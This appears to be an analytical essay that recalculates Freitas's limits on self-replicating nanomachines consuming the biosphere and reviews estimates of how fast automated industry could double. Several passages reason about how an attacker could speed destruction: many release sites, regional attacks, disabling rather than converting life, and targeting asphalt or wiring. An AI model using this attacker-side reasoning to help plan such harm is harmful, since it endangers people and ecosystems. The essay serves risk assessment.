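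Suppose one replicator with a τ of 100 seconds starts on land that carries 10 kg of living matter per square metre, and its descendants spread at 10 metres a second. After about 6,500 seconds, unchecked growth would need more carbon than the whole disc within reach contains, which by then is 65 kilometres in radius. After that, the machines can gain mass only as their front reaches new living matter, so their total mass grows with the square of time.

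Freitas chose a speed of 10 metres a second because it is roughly the average wind speed and close to the fastest he thought a microscopic flyer could move under its own power. He estimated the shortest time to reach the whole of the Earth's surface as the square root of the surface area per release site, divided by the speed. For a single site this comes to 26 days, which he rounded to 30. The time is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sites, so it falls to about three days for a hundred sites, six hours for ten thousand and 40 minutes for a million.

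Travel time therefore limits an accident much more than an attack. Machines from a single escape would take weeks to spread around the world, however quickly they copied themselves. To match the two-hour calculation, an attacker would need to release machines at nearly 90,000 evenly spaced sites. Freitas thought aircraft could distribute enough machines, and concluded that travel time alone doesn't prevent a very fast conversion. He also thought sophisticated machines might clump together into larger flyers and travel at 100 to 1,000 metres a second. Machines that can't fly would take much longer than the times in his table.

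### Ingredients and fuel

A replicator also needs the right elements, and living matter may not contain them in the right proportions. Freitas compared the composition of three published designs for molecular machine parts (a positioning device, a gas pump and a gear) with the composition of the human body and the Earth's crust. Sulphur was in shortest supply, making up between 3.65 and 7.98 per cent of the designs by weight but only about 0.2 per cent of the body and less of the crust. Dividing the designs' share by the body's, he estimated that gathering enough sulphur could make each copy take 19 to 41 times as long. Shortages of other elements could also lengthen the copying time, by up to 19-fold for nitrogen and up to 13-fold for phosphorus.

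A 41-fold delay would turn the two hours into three and a half days. The shortage would also limit how much the machines could build, since all living things together contain enough sulphur for less than a quarter of the final mass he assumed. The rest of the sulphur would have to come from soil and rock. He used the human body as a sample, which probably overstates the nitrogen and sulphur available, because most living matter is plants, and wood contains much less of both than flesh does.

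But a designer can avoid the shortage by using other elements. Freitas made this point about phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine, and the assembler that he and Merkle later designed contains no sulphur. It is made of carbon and hydrogen, apart from 30 atoms each of silicon and tin. The 41-fold delay applies only to a few designs from the 1990s, so a defender shouldn't count on it.

Fuel limits are harder to avoid by design. Drexler estimated that building carbon-rich products by straightforward methods would release about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram, which is the energy needed for building, E. Freitas estimated that a machine could recover about 10 megajoules per kilogram from living matter. At those figures, the living world holds enough energy to build only about 40 per cent of the machines in his calculation. Sunlight could supply the rest, but a full day of it provides at most a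 tenth of the energy stored in the plants on the same ground.

This shortage would do little to protect living things, because the machines would burn whatever they couldn't build with, releasing its carbon as carbon dioxide. Oxygen wouldn't run out, since burning all living matter would use only about 0.5 per cent of it. The length of the exponential phase depends on the logarithm of the final mass, so cutting that mass by 60 per cent shortens the phase by less than one τ.

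A machine that consumed fewer kinds of material would have fewer of these problems. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk might come from simple replicators that consume one uniform, energy-rich material, such as the asphalt in roads or the rubber in tyres. He estimated that the world's asphalt weighs only about 0.6 per cent as much as its living matter, so machines that consumed only asphalt could wreck roads without consuming the biosphere.

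### Regrowth

Plants grow back, so very slow replicators might never get ahead of them. Freitas made a low and a high estimate of the rate of regrowth. The low estimate is based on the extra carbon that forests and oceans were absorbing, about 5 × 10¹² kg a year, which corresponds to at least 2 × 10¹³ kg of new living matter. The high estimate is the world's total new plant growth, about 5 × 10¹⁴ kg a year. He concluded that replicators would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 per cent of living matter every year to outpace regrowth.

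The newer census roughly doubles those percentages, to between 0.8 and 20 per cent, because the same growth is divided by a smaller total. The upper figure is too high for machines that feed on land. Encyclopédie de l'environnement's *Distribution of biomass on the planet* reports that the ocean produces almost as much living matter each year as the continents, and new plankton does not replace a forest. Much of the growth on land also replaces leaves and roots that would have died anyway.

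Regrowth can therefore hold back only machines that take several years or more to consume the plants. It barely affects a population that doubles in hours, and it weakens as the plants disappear.

### The seabed and bare rock

Replicators could also multiply on nonliving material first and attack living things later. Freitas examined three places where this might happen, and in each, energy matters more than the supply of building material.

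Replicators on the seabed would have plenty of carbon. Methane trapped in and beneath icy deposits along the edges of the continents contains 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ kg of it, and the carbon dioxide in seawater contains another 3.8 × 10¹⁶ kg. Each store holds many times more carbon than all living things do. Freitas called machines that grew on the seabed and then came ashore "gray plankton".

Combining methane with carbon dioxide to make carbon and water releases only about 0.5 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. If E is 100 megajoules per kilogram, a machine must process 200 kilograms of carbon for every kilogram it adds to itself. Burning the methane would yield far more energy, but the oxygen would have to come from above, and Freitas imagined machines carrying it down in tiny pressurised tanks. The carbon dioxide is also dilute, with one kilogram of carbon in about 36 tonnes of seawater. Freitas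 derived no growth rate for the seabed. When he considered how to find such machines, he assumed a τ of 1,000 seconds, which is optimistic for machines that have to wait for oxygen deliveries.

Machines on bare rock ("gray lichens") could use silicon, aluminium, iron and oxygen, which are abundant. They would need sunlight, because most rock has already reacted with oxygen and contains little usable energy. Freitas assumed sunlight of 400 watts per square metre for eight hours a day over all the land on Earth, with the machines capturing 30 per cent of it. This gives an average of 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, more than 40 times his figure for photosynthesis worldwide. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, that power could build at most 6 × 10⁷ kg of machines a second. Matching the 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of living matter in his inventory would take about 2.6 years, by which time the machines would have consumed the top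 centimetre of the continents.

Because this growth is linear, its inputs affect the time much more than they do in the exponential case. Using the newer census halves the target, which halves the time to about 1.3 years. Using the low end of Freitas's range for sunlight, 100 watts per square metre, makes the time four times longer. If E were 10 megajoules per kilogram instead of 100, the time would be a tenth as long.

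The 2.6-year figure is also a poor measure of when the harm would begin. A single layer of machines, each two thousandths of a millimetre across, would cover all the land but weigh less than a ten-thousandth as much as all living things. Plants underneath would lose their light long before the machines outweighed them.

### The air

Airborne machines ("gray dust") would take carbon from carbon dioxide and energy from the sun. They would have to be made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, because the air contains only traces of anything else. Freitas thought such a design would be very difficult but possible in theory.

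A small machine copies itself faster in sunlight than a large one. The energy it needs depends on its volume and the light it catches depends on its cross-section, so its replication time τ is proportional to its radius. But the ultraviolet part of sunlight breaks chemical bonds, and a very small machine has no room for a shield. Freitas calculated that a core 59 nanometres in radius would need a graphite shield about 215 nanometres thick to survive long enough to make 64 copies. The shield would make up about 99 per cent of the machine's mass.

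He gave this machine a τ of about 2,750 seconds. Starting from one machine, the population would take about 63τ, or two days, to cast a combined shadow equal to the surface area of the Earth. The machines would then weigh about 3.7 × 10¹¹ kg in total. Spread evenly through the atmosphere, they would amount to 0.085 milligrams per cubic metre, not much more than the dust in the air of an ordinary industrial city.

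Two days is too fast even on his own assumptions. For a machine of that size, his formula gives a τ of 2,750 seconds only if sunlight supplies about 530 watts per square metre, but he stated a range of 100 to 400. Within that range, τ is between 3,700 and 14,700 seconds, and the exponential phase lasts between 2.7 and 11 days. Allowing for night would at least double those times. He also left out travel, which would add weeks if all the machines came from one place.

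Once the machines shade one another, growth stops being exponential. Additional machines catch only light that others would have used, so total output stays constant however many there are. Freitas called this the "opacity brake effect". He calculated that the machines would take another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air at about 1.4 × 10⁸ kg a second.

The 72-day figure is too low because Freitas underestimated the mass of carbon in the air. Carbon dioxide made up 0.0362 per cent of air molecules at the time, but he listed its abundance as 0.0099 per cent because he had multiplied its share of molecules by carbon's share of its mass, 12/44. This figure works in his formula for how quickly carbon reaches a machine, because he then multiplies it by the mass of a whole carbon dioxide molecule. It doesn't give carbon's share of the atmosphere's mass, because a carbon dioxide molecule is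 about one and a half times as heavy as an average molecule of air. The air therefore held about 7.7 × 10¹⁴ kg of carbon, not 5.2 × 10¹⁴ kg. At the same output, the linear phase would last about 107 days instead of 72, and the exponential phase wouldn't change.

The same calculation contains a larger error. Freitas stated that a machine one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) in radius would need 12,300 seconds to collect its carbon from the air, but his formula and inputs give about 12 seconds. A missed conversion from litres to cubic metres would produce this thousandfold difference. Because the machines can collect carbon quickly, sunlight is the only one of the two that limits their replication. Freitas had concluded that carbon was the main limit on airborne machines and that sunlight happened to give a similar replication time. The error does not affect his estimate of τ, which he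 took from the sunlight formula.

Shading would slow the machines too late to protect anything that needs light. When the combined shadows equal the Earth's surface area, some overlap, so about 37 per cent of direct sunlight still gets through. Freitas treated this point as complete darkness. If output stays constant, two more layers take only two replication times and cut the light to about 5 per cent. At Freitas's original τ, that takes an hour and a half, and nearly all of the carbon is still in the air.

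## How much does waste heat slow the consumption of the biosphere?

Freitas considered waste heat a tighter limit on replicators than food, fuel or travel. Building machines releases heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate that depends on its temperature. Replicators working at the two-hour pace would release heat far faster than the Earth could radiate it. In his best-known result, machines that warm the Earth by no more than about 4°C need about 20 months to consume the biosphere.

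The 20-month estimate is wrong because of arithmetic errors. With the correct masses, and no more heat than living things could supply, replicators could consume the biosphere in about a month within the same 4°C limit on warming. An attacker who ignored the warming, or attacked only one region, could be faster still.

### The heat balance

By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a surface radiates energy at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The whole Earth radiates 4πR²εσT⁴, where R is the Earth's radius, T is its surface temperature, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴) and ε is the emissivity, the ratio of the surface's radiation to that of a perfect radiator at the same temperature. Freitas set ε at 0.97, which makes the total 2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ watts.

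The Earth already has to radiate away the sunlight it absorbs, which he put at 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. Replicators can use only what is left:

P = 2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts

With no replicators, the temperature is 281 K. If it is allowed to reach 285 K, the replicators can release about 10¹⁶ watts. This limit rises to 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts at 300 K and 3.7 × 10¹⁷ watts at 373 K, the boiling point of water.

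Freitas converted this power into a time by dividing the heat released during the last doubling, when half of the final machines are built, by P. He calculated the heat by multiplying E, the energy needed to build each kilogram of machines, by the mass of all living things, 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. If E is 100 megajoules per kilogram, the heat is 5 × 10²³ joules, and at 10¹⁶ watts the Earth needs 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months, to shed it.

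The table converts the main rows of his results into everyday units. Each entry is the shortest possible time for the last doubling.

| Surface temperature | E = 0.1 MJ/kg | E = 1 MJ/kg | E = 10 MJ/kg | E = 100 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months | about 20 months |
| 300 K | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 320 K | 1 hour | 11 hours | 5 days | 6 or 7 weeks |
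| 373 K | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 500 K | 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 8 hours | 3 or 4 days |

The temperatures in the hotter rows would cause problems for the machines themselves. Water boils at 373 K at normal pressure, so above that temperature the machines could no longer rely on chemistry in solution. Glucose caramelises at 433 K, and wood can catch fire at about 500 K. Diamond machines might survive such temperatures, but the biomass they consume would burn.

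The heat limit takes effect very early in the population's growth. A population of mass M that copies itself in time τ releases ME/τ watts, where E is the energy released per kilogram copied, so it reaches the limit of P watts when M = Pτ/E. If τ is 100 seconds, E is 100 megajoules per kilogram and the temperature is 300 K, that mass is about 5 × 10¹⁰ kg, or 0.001 per cent of living matter. The descendants of a single machine would reach it in under two hours.

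Once waste heat limits the machines, their growth is no longer exponential. They can add only a fixed mass each second, so every doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the last doubling takes a time t, the earlier ones take t/2, t/4 and so on, and the whole heat-limited phase lasts about 2t. Freitas applied this rule at 300 K and got about seven months. His 20-month figure for complete ecophagy covers only the last doubling, so by the same rule the whole phase would take more than three years.

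### Recounting the heat

A larger error has the opposite effect. E is the heat released per kilogram of new machine, but Freitas multiplied it by the mass of everything alive, 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. He had already said that at most about 23 per cent of living matter, roughly its carbon content, could become machines, and the last doubling builds only half of those. The correct mass is therefore about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ kg. With that mass, the last doubling takes about ten weeks and the whole phase about twenty.

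The same slip affects his count of the doublings left once the limit takes effect at 300 K. He gave about 17, the number needed to reach the mass of all living things, but reaching the mass of the machines takes 14 or 15.

Under a heat limit, the time the machines need is proportional to the mass they build, so the amount of living matter makes a real difference. In unlimited growth, time depended on the logarithm of that mass, and halving the food saved only about a minute. With the 550 billion tonnes of living carbon that Bar-On and colleagues counted in 2018, the whole phase falls to about nine weeks. The total has probably changed little since then. According to INRAE's *Most of the carbon sequestered on land is stored in soil and water* (2025), only about 6 per cent of the carbon that the land took up over the previous 30 years went into living things.

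Freitas's model also needs adjusting because it assumes that the Earth absorbs all the sunlight that reaches it and has no greenhouse effect. The real Earth reflects about 30 per cent of that sunlight and has an average surface temperature of about 288 K. Freitas said that using the Earth's actual emissivity, 0.69, would lengthen his times by about 40 per cent. But if the sunlight term stays the same, putting 0.69 into his equation gives a temperature of 306 K before any replicators appear, so the rows for 285 K and 300 K would be impossible.

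A formula from Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, allows for both reflection and the greenhouse effect. For the present Earth, it becomes:

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

ΔT is the warming in degrees, Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, and 238 is the absorbed sunlight in the same units. A warming of 4°C requires 13.5 watts of waste heat per square metre, or 6.9 × 10¹⁵ watts worldwide, which is more than 300 times the heat humanity now releases. This is about 30 per cent less than Freitas allowed, so the times become about 40 per cent longer. His correction was therefore about right, although his equation doesn't produce it.

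The last correction concerns the source of the heat. Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015), in *Human domination of the biosphere*, estimated the chemical energy in all living things at about 1.9 × 10²² joules. The last doubling in Freitas's calculation releases 26 times as much, and five times his own estimate of 10²³ joules for burning the entire biosphere. His estimate is also too high, because he multiplied the energy content of dry wood by a total mass based on the human body, which is mostly water.

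Sunlight could supply more energy for building, and most of it wouldn't count against the limit, because sunlight the Earth absorbs turns into heat whether or not a machine uses it first. The only extra heat comes from light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, a perfectly black collector adds 30 per cent as much heat as burning fuel for the same power.

Consuming the biosphere can therefore add at most about 1.9 × 10²² joules of heat from fuel. At the 4°C limit, the Earth sheds this heat in 32 days. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it, and E is 100 megajoules per kilogram throughout.

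| Calculation at 4°C of warming | Last doubling | Whole heat-limited phase |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's original figures | about 20 months | about 39 months |
| Counting only the mass of new machines | 68 days | 137 days |
| Using the newer census of living matter | 33 days | 65 days |
| Allowing for reflection and the greenhouse effect | 46 days | 92 days |
| Capping the heat at the energy in living things | 16 days | 32 days |

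In the last row, the machines run out of fuel before they run out of carbon, so at most about a third of the living carbon becomes machines.

### How much energy would a replicator waste?

All of these times depend on the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, which readers challenged almost at once.

The cryptographer Hal Finney objected in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) that Freitas's paper assumed advanced machines would be less efficient than plants, which by Freitas's own account appeared to manage with 38 megajoules per kilogram. Lowering E to 10 megajoules per kilogram would cut the time at 300 K from seven months to about three weeks. Finney added that Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram was for designs in which saving energy was not a priority, whereas an attacker trying to stay hidden would make it one.

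Freitas gave several reasons for the high figure. It roughly matches the energy of the strongest chemical bonds. A machine that can digest every kind of living matter would have to be very complex, which he thought made a wasteful design more likely. He also doubted that early molecular manufacturing would be much more efficient than enzymes, which evolution has been refining for billions of years. Drexler argued that E could in theory be as low as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram if almost every step were reversible, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

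The comparison with plants is wrong in two ways. Freitas got the figure of 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon by dividing the power that plants use by the carbon they fix. In his 1999 book, he had calculated that power from the energy needed to turn carbon dioxide into plant matter, most of which stays in the plant and so isn't waste heat. Schramski and colleagues use nearly the same figure, 35 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, for the energy stored in living matter. Freitas's figure also omits the heat that leaves produce from most of the sunlight they absorb, so a plant's true waste heat per kilogram is much higher than 38 megajoules.

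Finney's point about design priorities is stronger. Diamond contains about 33 megajoules per kilogram more energy than the carbon dioxide it could be made from, and the carbon in living things contains about 35 more. Turning living carbon into diamond therefore needs almost no net energy. The 100-megajoule figure is a guess about how wasteful the machinery would be, so better engineering could lower it.

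Robert Bradbury, who had reviewed drafts of the paper, defended the guess. He argued that greater efficiency reduces speed, because reversible operations are slow and cells save energy by letting molecules drift into place (Bradbury 2000). He knew of no evidence that a system could be both fast and efficient, and he expected early machines to do worse than biology.

A replicator under a heat limit gains little from copying itself quickly. Suppose one machine copies itself in 100 seconds and wastes 100 megajoules per kilogram, while another takes 10,000 seconds and wastes 10. The fast machine's descendants reach the 4°C limit in under two hours, then need about a month to convert all the living carbon. The slow machine's descendants take about eight days to reach the limit but only nine more to convert the carbon, so they finish first.

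Lowering E from 100 to 38 megajoules per kilogram barely changes the upper limit of 32 days, because the energy in living things already caps the heat. Below about 35, the time falls in proportion to E, to about nine days at 10 and a little over two hours at 0.1, which is about as long as it would take with no heat limit. The 32-day limit is therefore a poor guide to very efficient replicators, though a reasonable one for crude replicators.

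### An attacker who ignores the warming

Freitas chose the 4°C figure because he thought it was close to the point at which climate measurements would immediately reveal the machines, not because it is a physical barrier. A more cautious attacker would need longer. In his 1999 book, Freitas took 10¹⁵ watts as the most waste heat that the Earth could tolerate, which would warm it by about 0.6°C. At that rate, releasing the energy stored in all living things would take about seven months.

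Finney called the 20-month scenario "absurd", arguing that people would notice that New York had disappeared long before they noticed the warming. Bradbury agreed that the scenario made little sense as a forecast and said the paper was meant only to set general limits.

In a follow-up message, Finney described an attacker who spreads replicators widely in advance and lets them grow until the Earth reaches the boiling point of water. He calculated that after warming the Earth by 4°C, their heat output would need only six or seven more doublings to bring it to that point, which would take minutes. Freitas's equation gives a similar figure of five or six doublings.

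However, those minutes are how long the machines' heat output takes to rise, not how long the Earth takes to warm up. Heating the atmosphere by 85°C would take about 4.5 × 10²³ joules, more than 20 times the energy in all living things, so replicators that live only on the biosphere can't boil the planet. If they burned the whole biosphere and all of the heat stayed in the air, the air would warm by less than 4°C on average.

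Freitas's limit is also weaker for a short attack, because his equation gives the temperature at which the Earth would eventually settle if the heat kept coming, and the attack would be over long before then. He recognised that the oceans could absorb the heat while warming by only about 0.01°C, but argued that it would not reach them in time. Because still air conducts heat poorly, the heat would build up in the machines and the living matter they were consuming. He calculated that it could raise their temperature by about 5,000 degrees. Correcting for the water in living matter reduces this to about 2,500 degrees, which is still far too hot.

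A fast attacker is therefore limited by how quickly each patch of ground can lose heat. The average square metre of land carries living matter with about 110 megajoules of chemical energy. By Freitas's equation, a surface just below the boiling point can shed about 720 watts per square metre on top of the sunlight it absorbs. At that rate, a square metre would take just under two days to shed all 110 megajoules. Rising hot air and evaporating water would speed this up, while a dense forest would take longer because it holds more energy. Freitas left convection out of his estimate and said it needed further study.

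Two days is about 20 times longer than the time calculated without a heat limit, but far shorter than 20 months. Peter McCluskey, another early reader, proposed that replicators could shorten the time by moving heat from the edge of their advance to land they had already consumed, though he didn't work out how much this would help (McCluskey 2000). They could also break down living matter at moderate temperatures first and leave the hotter steps until later.

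McCluskey's most important objection was that replicators don't have to convert living things to kill them. A machine could turn a tenth of the matter it reaches into copies and store the rest. At the 4°C limit and 100 megajoules per kilogram, replicators would take about nine days to turn a tenth of all living carbon into copies. He concluded that a proper limit should start from the least energy needed to disable life, including the energy to build the machines that do it.

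He was right, and Freitas's own two-phase attack shows why. The machines may reach the critical number that ends the build phase while their total mass is still far below the level at which heat slows them. With a τ of 100 seconds, they could reach about 7 million tonnes, or 46 milligrams per square metre of land, before their heat output exceeded the 4°C allowance. With a τ of 10,000 seconds, they could reach a hundred times as much. Nobody knows how much damage such a population could do, because that depends on machines that don't exist.

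There is a firmer limit on waste heat that continues for years. As the surface warms, water vapour makes the atmosphere more opaque to outgoing radiation, until further warming no longer increases the amount the Earth radiates to space. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012) puts this maximum at around 300 watts per square metre, and *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) gives a range of 280 to 310. The Earth already absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight, which leaves roughly 40 to 70 for waste heat. Beyond that, the planet would keep warming until its oceans evaporated.

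The 300 K row of Freitas's table allows the machines about 100 watts of waste heat per square metre, and the hotter rows allow more. The real Earth could not keep shedding that much heat on top of the heat it gets from sunlight. Living matter could supply 60 watts per square metre for only about a week, so this limit matters more for machines with a lasting source of energy, such as nuclear power.

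### Attacks on a single region

Freitas's limit treats the Earth as one uniform surface. If only one region releases heat, wind can carry some of it away, so the region may be able to release much more per square metre than the Earth as a whole could.

The waste heat people already produce gives some evidence of how well wind carries heat away. *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* puts this heat at 0.028 watts per square metre worldwide, 0.39 over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe. In its climate simulations, these levels caused no significant continental-scale warming, but under a scenario for 2100, continents warmed by 0.4 to 0.9°C. Slides on the same work give 4.2 watts per square metre for the Netherlands in 2005 and report significant warming in places that release more than 3.

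Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with the simulations for the year 2100 in the continental United States and western Europe. For waste heat of 1.2 watts per square metre, the formula predicts 0.36°C of warming if each region has to radiate its own heat, and the simulations gave between 0.44 and 0.54°C. Wind therefore seems to carry little heat away from regions that large, although a replicator attack would release much more heat than this comparison covers.

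Machines confined to a smaller region could release heat faster, because wind would carry some of it away. Suppose that a wind of 10 metres a second blows across a region 100 kilometres wide, and that the heat mixes evenly into the lowest kilometre of air. The wind replaces that air in under three hours. The machines could release about 480 watts per square metre, 35 times the global limit, before the air leaving the region was 4°C warmer than the air entering it. At that rate, they could release all the energy in the average amount of living matter per square metre in less than three days. For a region 1,000 kilometres wide, the limit falls to 48 watts per square metre and the time rises to about four weeks. At a width of around 3,500 kilometres, wind carries away no more heat than the global limit allows.

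The heat limit protects a small country much less than it protects the world as a whole. An attacker could consume one region in days with only modest warming downwind, but could not do the same everywhere at once, because wind would bring in air already heated by other regions.

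## How fast could replicators outgrow or consume an industrial base?

An attacker could defeat a rival by targeting its industrial base rather than the biosphere. This base consists of the factories, power supply, machines and materials the rival uses to make everything else, including weapons. Microscopic machines could consume parts of it. Alternatively, the attacker's automated factories could copy themselves until they outproduce the rival's and then overwhelm the rival.

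Replicators could not consume most of an industrial base, so they would damage it mainly by consuming a few energy-rich materials. Outgrowing a rival's industry is the larger danger, though probably a slower one. Fully automated industry using today's production methods could double about once a year, but doubling in days would require machines that nobody knows how to build.

### Machines that eat roads and wiring

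Freitas put the asphalt in the world's roads at 0.6 per cent of the mass of living matter, or about 3 × 10¹³ kg. He assumed that the 4 million miles of paved road in the United States made up a quarter of the world total. Some 10 billion tyres, including those in scrap heaps, added another 0.003 per cent.

Even this overstates the usable material, because an asphalt road is mostly crushed stone. Freitas's figure is equivalent to a little over a tonne per metre of road, which is about right for two lanes of stone and tar several centimetres thick. Only about 5 per cent of that mixture is tarry binder that a machine could burn or build with, or about 1.5 × 10¹² kg in total.

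Human-made objects now weigh about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg, close to the dry weight of all living things. Road asphalt makes up about 3 per cent of that mass on Freitas's figure, and the binder in the asphalt makes up just over 0.1 per cent of it. Most of the rest is concrete, gravel, brick and metal.

The damage could still be severe, because a road without its binder is loose gravel. Cars, trucks and aircraft would also spread the machines, since they all roll on the same kind of surface. Freitas listed electrical insulation, uniform textiles such as cotton and polyester, and paper money as similar targets. Losing the insulation could disable equipment whose copper and steel the replicators couldn't use. He thought regular monitoring and decontamination might stop such machines, which seems more plausible for roads than for wiring inside walls.

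Waste heat would slow these machines too. If the average road is seven metres wide, each square metre holds about 8 kg of binder, which contains roughly 300 megajoules of chemical energy. The ground can shed about 720 watts per square metre before water boils, so burning all the binder would take about five days, or less in a wind.

### Why concrete, rock and steel are poor food

Concrete, like most rock, offers a replicator almost no energy because its ingredients have already combined with oxygen. Freitas calculated that natural radioactivity in rock supplies at most 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ watts per cubic metre, whereas nanomachine designs typically need at least 100,000.

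Smelting strips the oxygen from metal ores, and a machine could get energy by putting it back. This reaction can release no more than the minimum energy needed to turn the ore into metal. Damon Binder's 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts that minimum at 6.6 megajoules per kilogram for steel and 29 for aluminium, compared with about 19 megajoules per kilogram in dry wood. If building a replicator takes 100 megajoules per kilogram, the machine would have to rust about 15 kg of steel to add one kilogram to itself. Steel also contains very little carbon to build with. Aluminium holds more energy per kilogram than wood, but industry uses far less of it than of steel.

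Coal has plenty of carbon and energy. Freitas estimated that the world's coal contains 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ kg of carbon, 9 to 18 times his estimate for living things. But there is almost no oxygen deep underground to burn it with. Some bacteria live on buried fuel anyway, and they have not consumed the industrial base. Those in the Antrim Shale produce about 12 million cubic metres of natural gas a day from the remains of ancient algae.

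### Factories that build factories

An automated industry can be a replicator even if no single machine in it can copy itself, as long as the industry makes all of its own parts, including the robots that do the work.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, described in 2025 how such an "industrial explosion" might unfold. AI would first direct human workers, which they guessed might raise output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers, and much smaller machines might eventually replace the robots.

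The world's stock of robots most recently took about six years to double. That pace reflects how many robots customers wanted and could use, so it is weak evidence of how fast robots could build robots. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimated a doubling time of around a year, rather than a month or a decade, for fully automated factories with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour.

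Davidson and Hadshar based their fastest estimate on fast-breeding animals with brains, because they doubted that anything as simple as bacteria, which can double within hours, could go on to build a modern economy. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar took days or weeks as a reasonable limit on how fast very advanced machines could double.

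Robots would become cheaper to make as manufacturers gained experience, which would shorten the doubling time from one year towards the faster figure. If the cost of making a robot halves, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after production has doubled about three times. Davidson and Hadshar guessed that robots would need between one and five doublings. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, ten doublings take about five and a half years, compared with ten years if the doubling time stays constant. They take seven and a half years if each halving needs five doublings, and two years if it needs only one.

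However, the Earth may run out of room first, as Davidson and Hadshar recognised. Cutting the doubling time from a year to two days means halving it seven or eight times. If each halving takes three doublings of the robot population, that requires about 22 doublings. A million robots weighing 100 kg each would by then weigh about 6 × 10¹⁴ kg in total, half the weight of everything people have made. Unless learning is much faster than in most industries, ordinary factories won't come to double as fast as insects just by making more of themselves.

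### A growth rate from government statistics

Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, worked out the one-year figure in much more detail. He combined the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, with data on how much equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out. He then calculated the fastest the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything.

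An economy with a single product shows how this works. Each unit of annual output has to cover the product that goes into making it (a), the replacement of worn-out equipment (d) and the new equipment needed for growth (gb):

1 = a + d + gb

Here b is the stock of equipment needed per unit of annual output and g is the growth rate. If a is 0.5, d is 0.05 and b is 0.8, then g is 0.56 a year and output doubles in about 15 months. The full calculation replaces these numbers with tables covering every industry to find the mix of industries that grows fastest.

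Robots and computers take the place of workers. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks, so robots are not the main constraint. In the fastest-growing economy that *The AI Industrial Explosion* models, they make up only 1.4 per cent of output, while construction and machinery together make up more than a third. The table shows how Binder's doubling time lengthens as he adds costs and delays.

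| Assumption added at each step | All plants staffed day and night, with normal stoppages | No stoppages at all |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

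These rates apply to an economy already reorganised for growth. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) therefore expected total output to take several years to double for the first time, even after AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do human work at a competitive cost) arrives. Binder expected electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two.

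Better use of known methods could speed up growth. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months for an economy that no longer needs offices, builds cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and returns to older methods where they suit it. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel, which is an advantage when robots make labour cheap.

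Construction delays make it harder to speed up growth further. If equipment could produce its own value k times a year but each new piece took a time L to start work, the growth rate g would satisfy g = ke^(−gL). With k at 4 and a delay of six months, the doubling time is 4.9 months, compared with 2.1 months without the delay. Doubling k to 8 with the same delay shortens the doubling time only to 3.5 months.

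### Bottlenecks

One scarce input can stall growth even when everything else is plentiful. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced computer chips would be that input, because chipmaking is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, and that a sector with long lead times can compensate by growing larger. He admitted that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a broader category in the tables.

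That admission matters because the tables record dollars, and a small bill for an essential machine doesn't mean a buyer can get a thousand times as many by paying a thousand times as much. Binder's argument is stronger for an economy that can get by with older chips, which would probably be easier to produce in bulk than the most advanced ones.

He gave a similar answer to the objection that robots will never do everything. If people still have to do one task in twenty, those freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. This works much less well if the remaining task requires a rare skill rather than one almost anyone can learn.

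Raw materials look less restrictive. Binder assumed that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per unit of output over the first several doublings, and this barely changed the growth rate. Oil is the exception because building enough equipment for a fourfold expansion would use up most of the reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power would slow growth to a doubling time closer to two years than one at today's costs.

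Growth of this kind does not yet show up in economic statistics. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* found no decisive evidence of a transformation in its twelve indicators. Binder's calculation estimates how fast automated industry could grow once it exists, but does not predict when that will be.

### How fast can a power supply copy itself?

Solar panels can't multiply faster than they collect the energy needed to make more panels. Today's panels take about a year to collect that much energy, which some critics of Davidson and Hadshar took as the minimum doubling time for any solar-powered industry.

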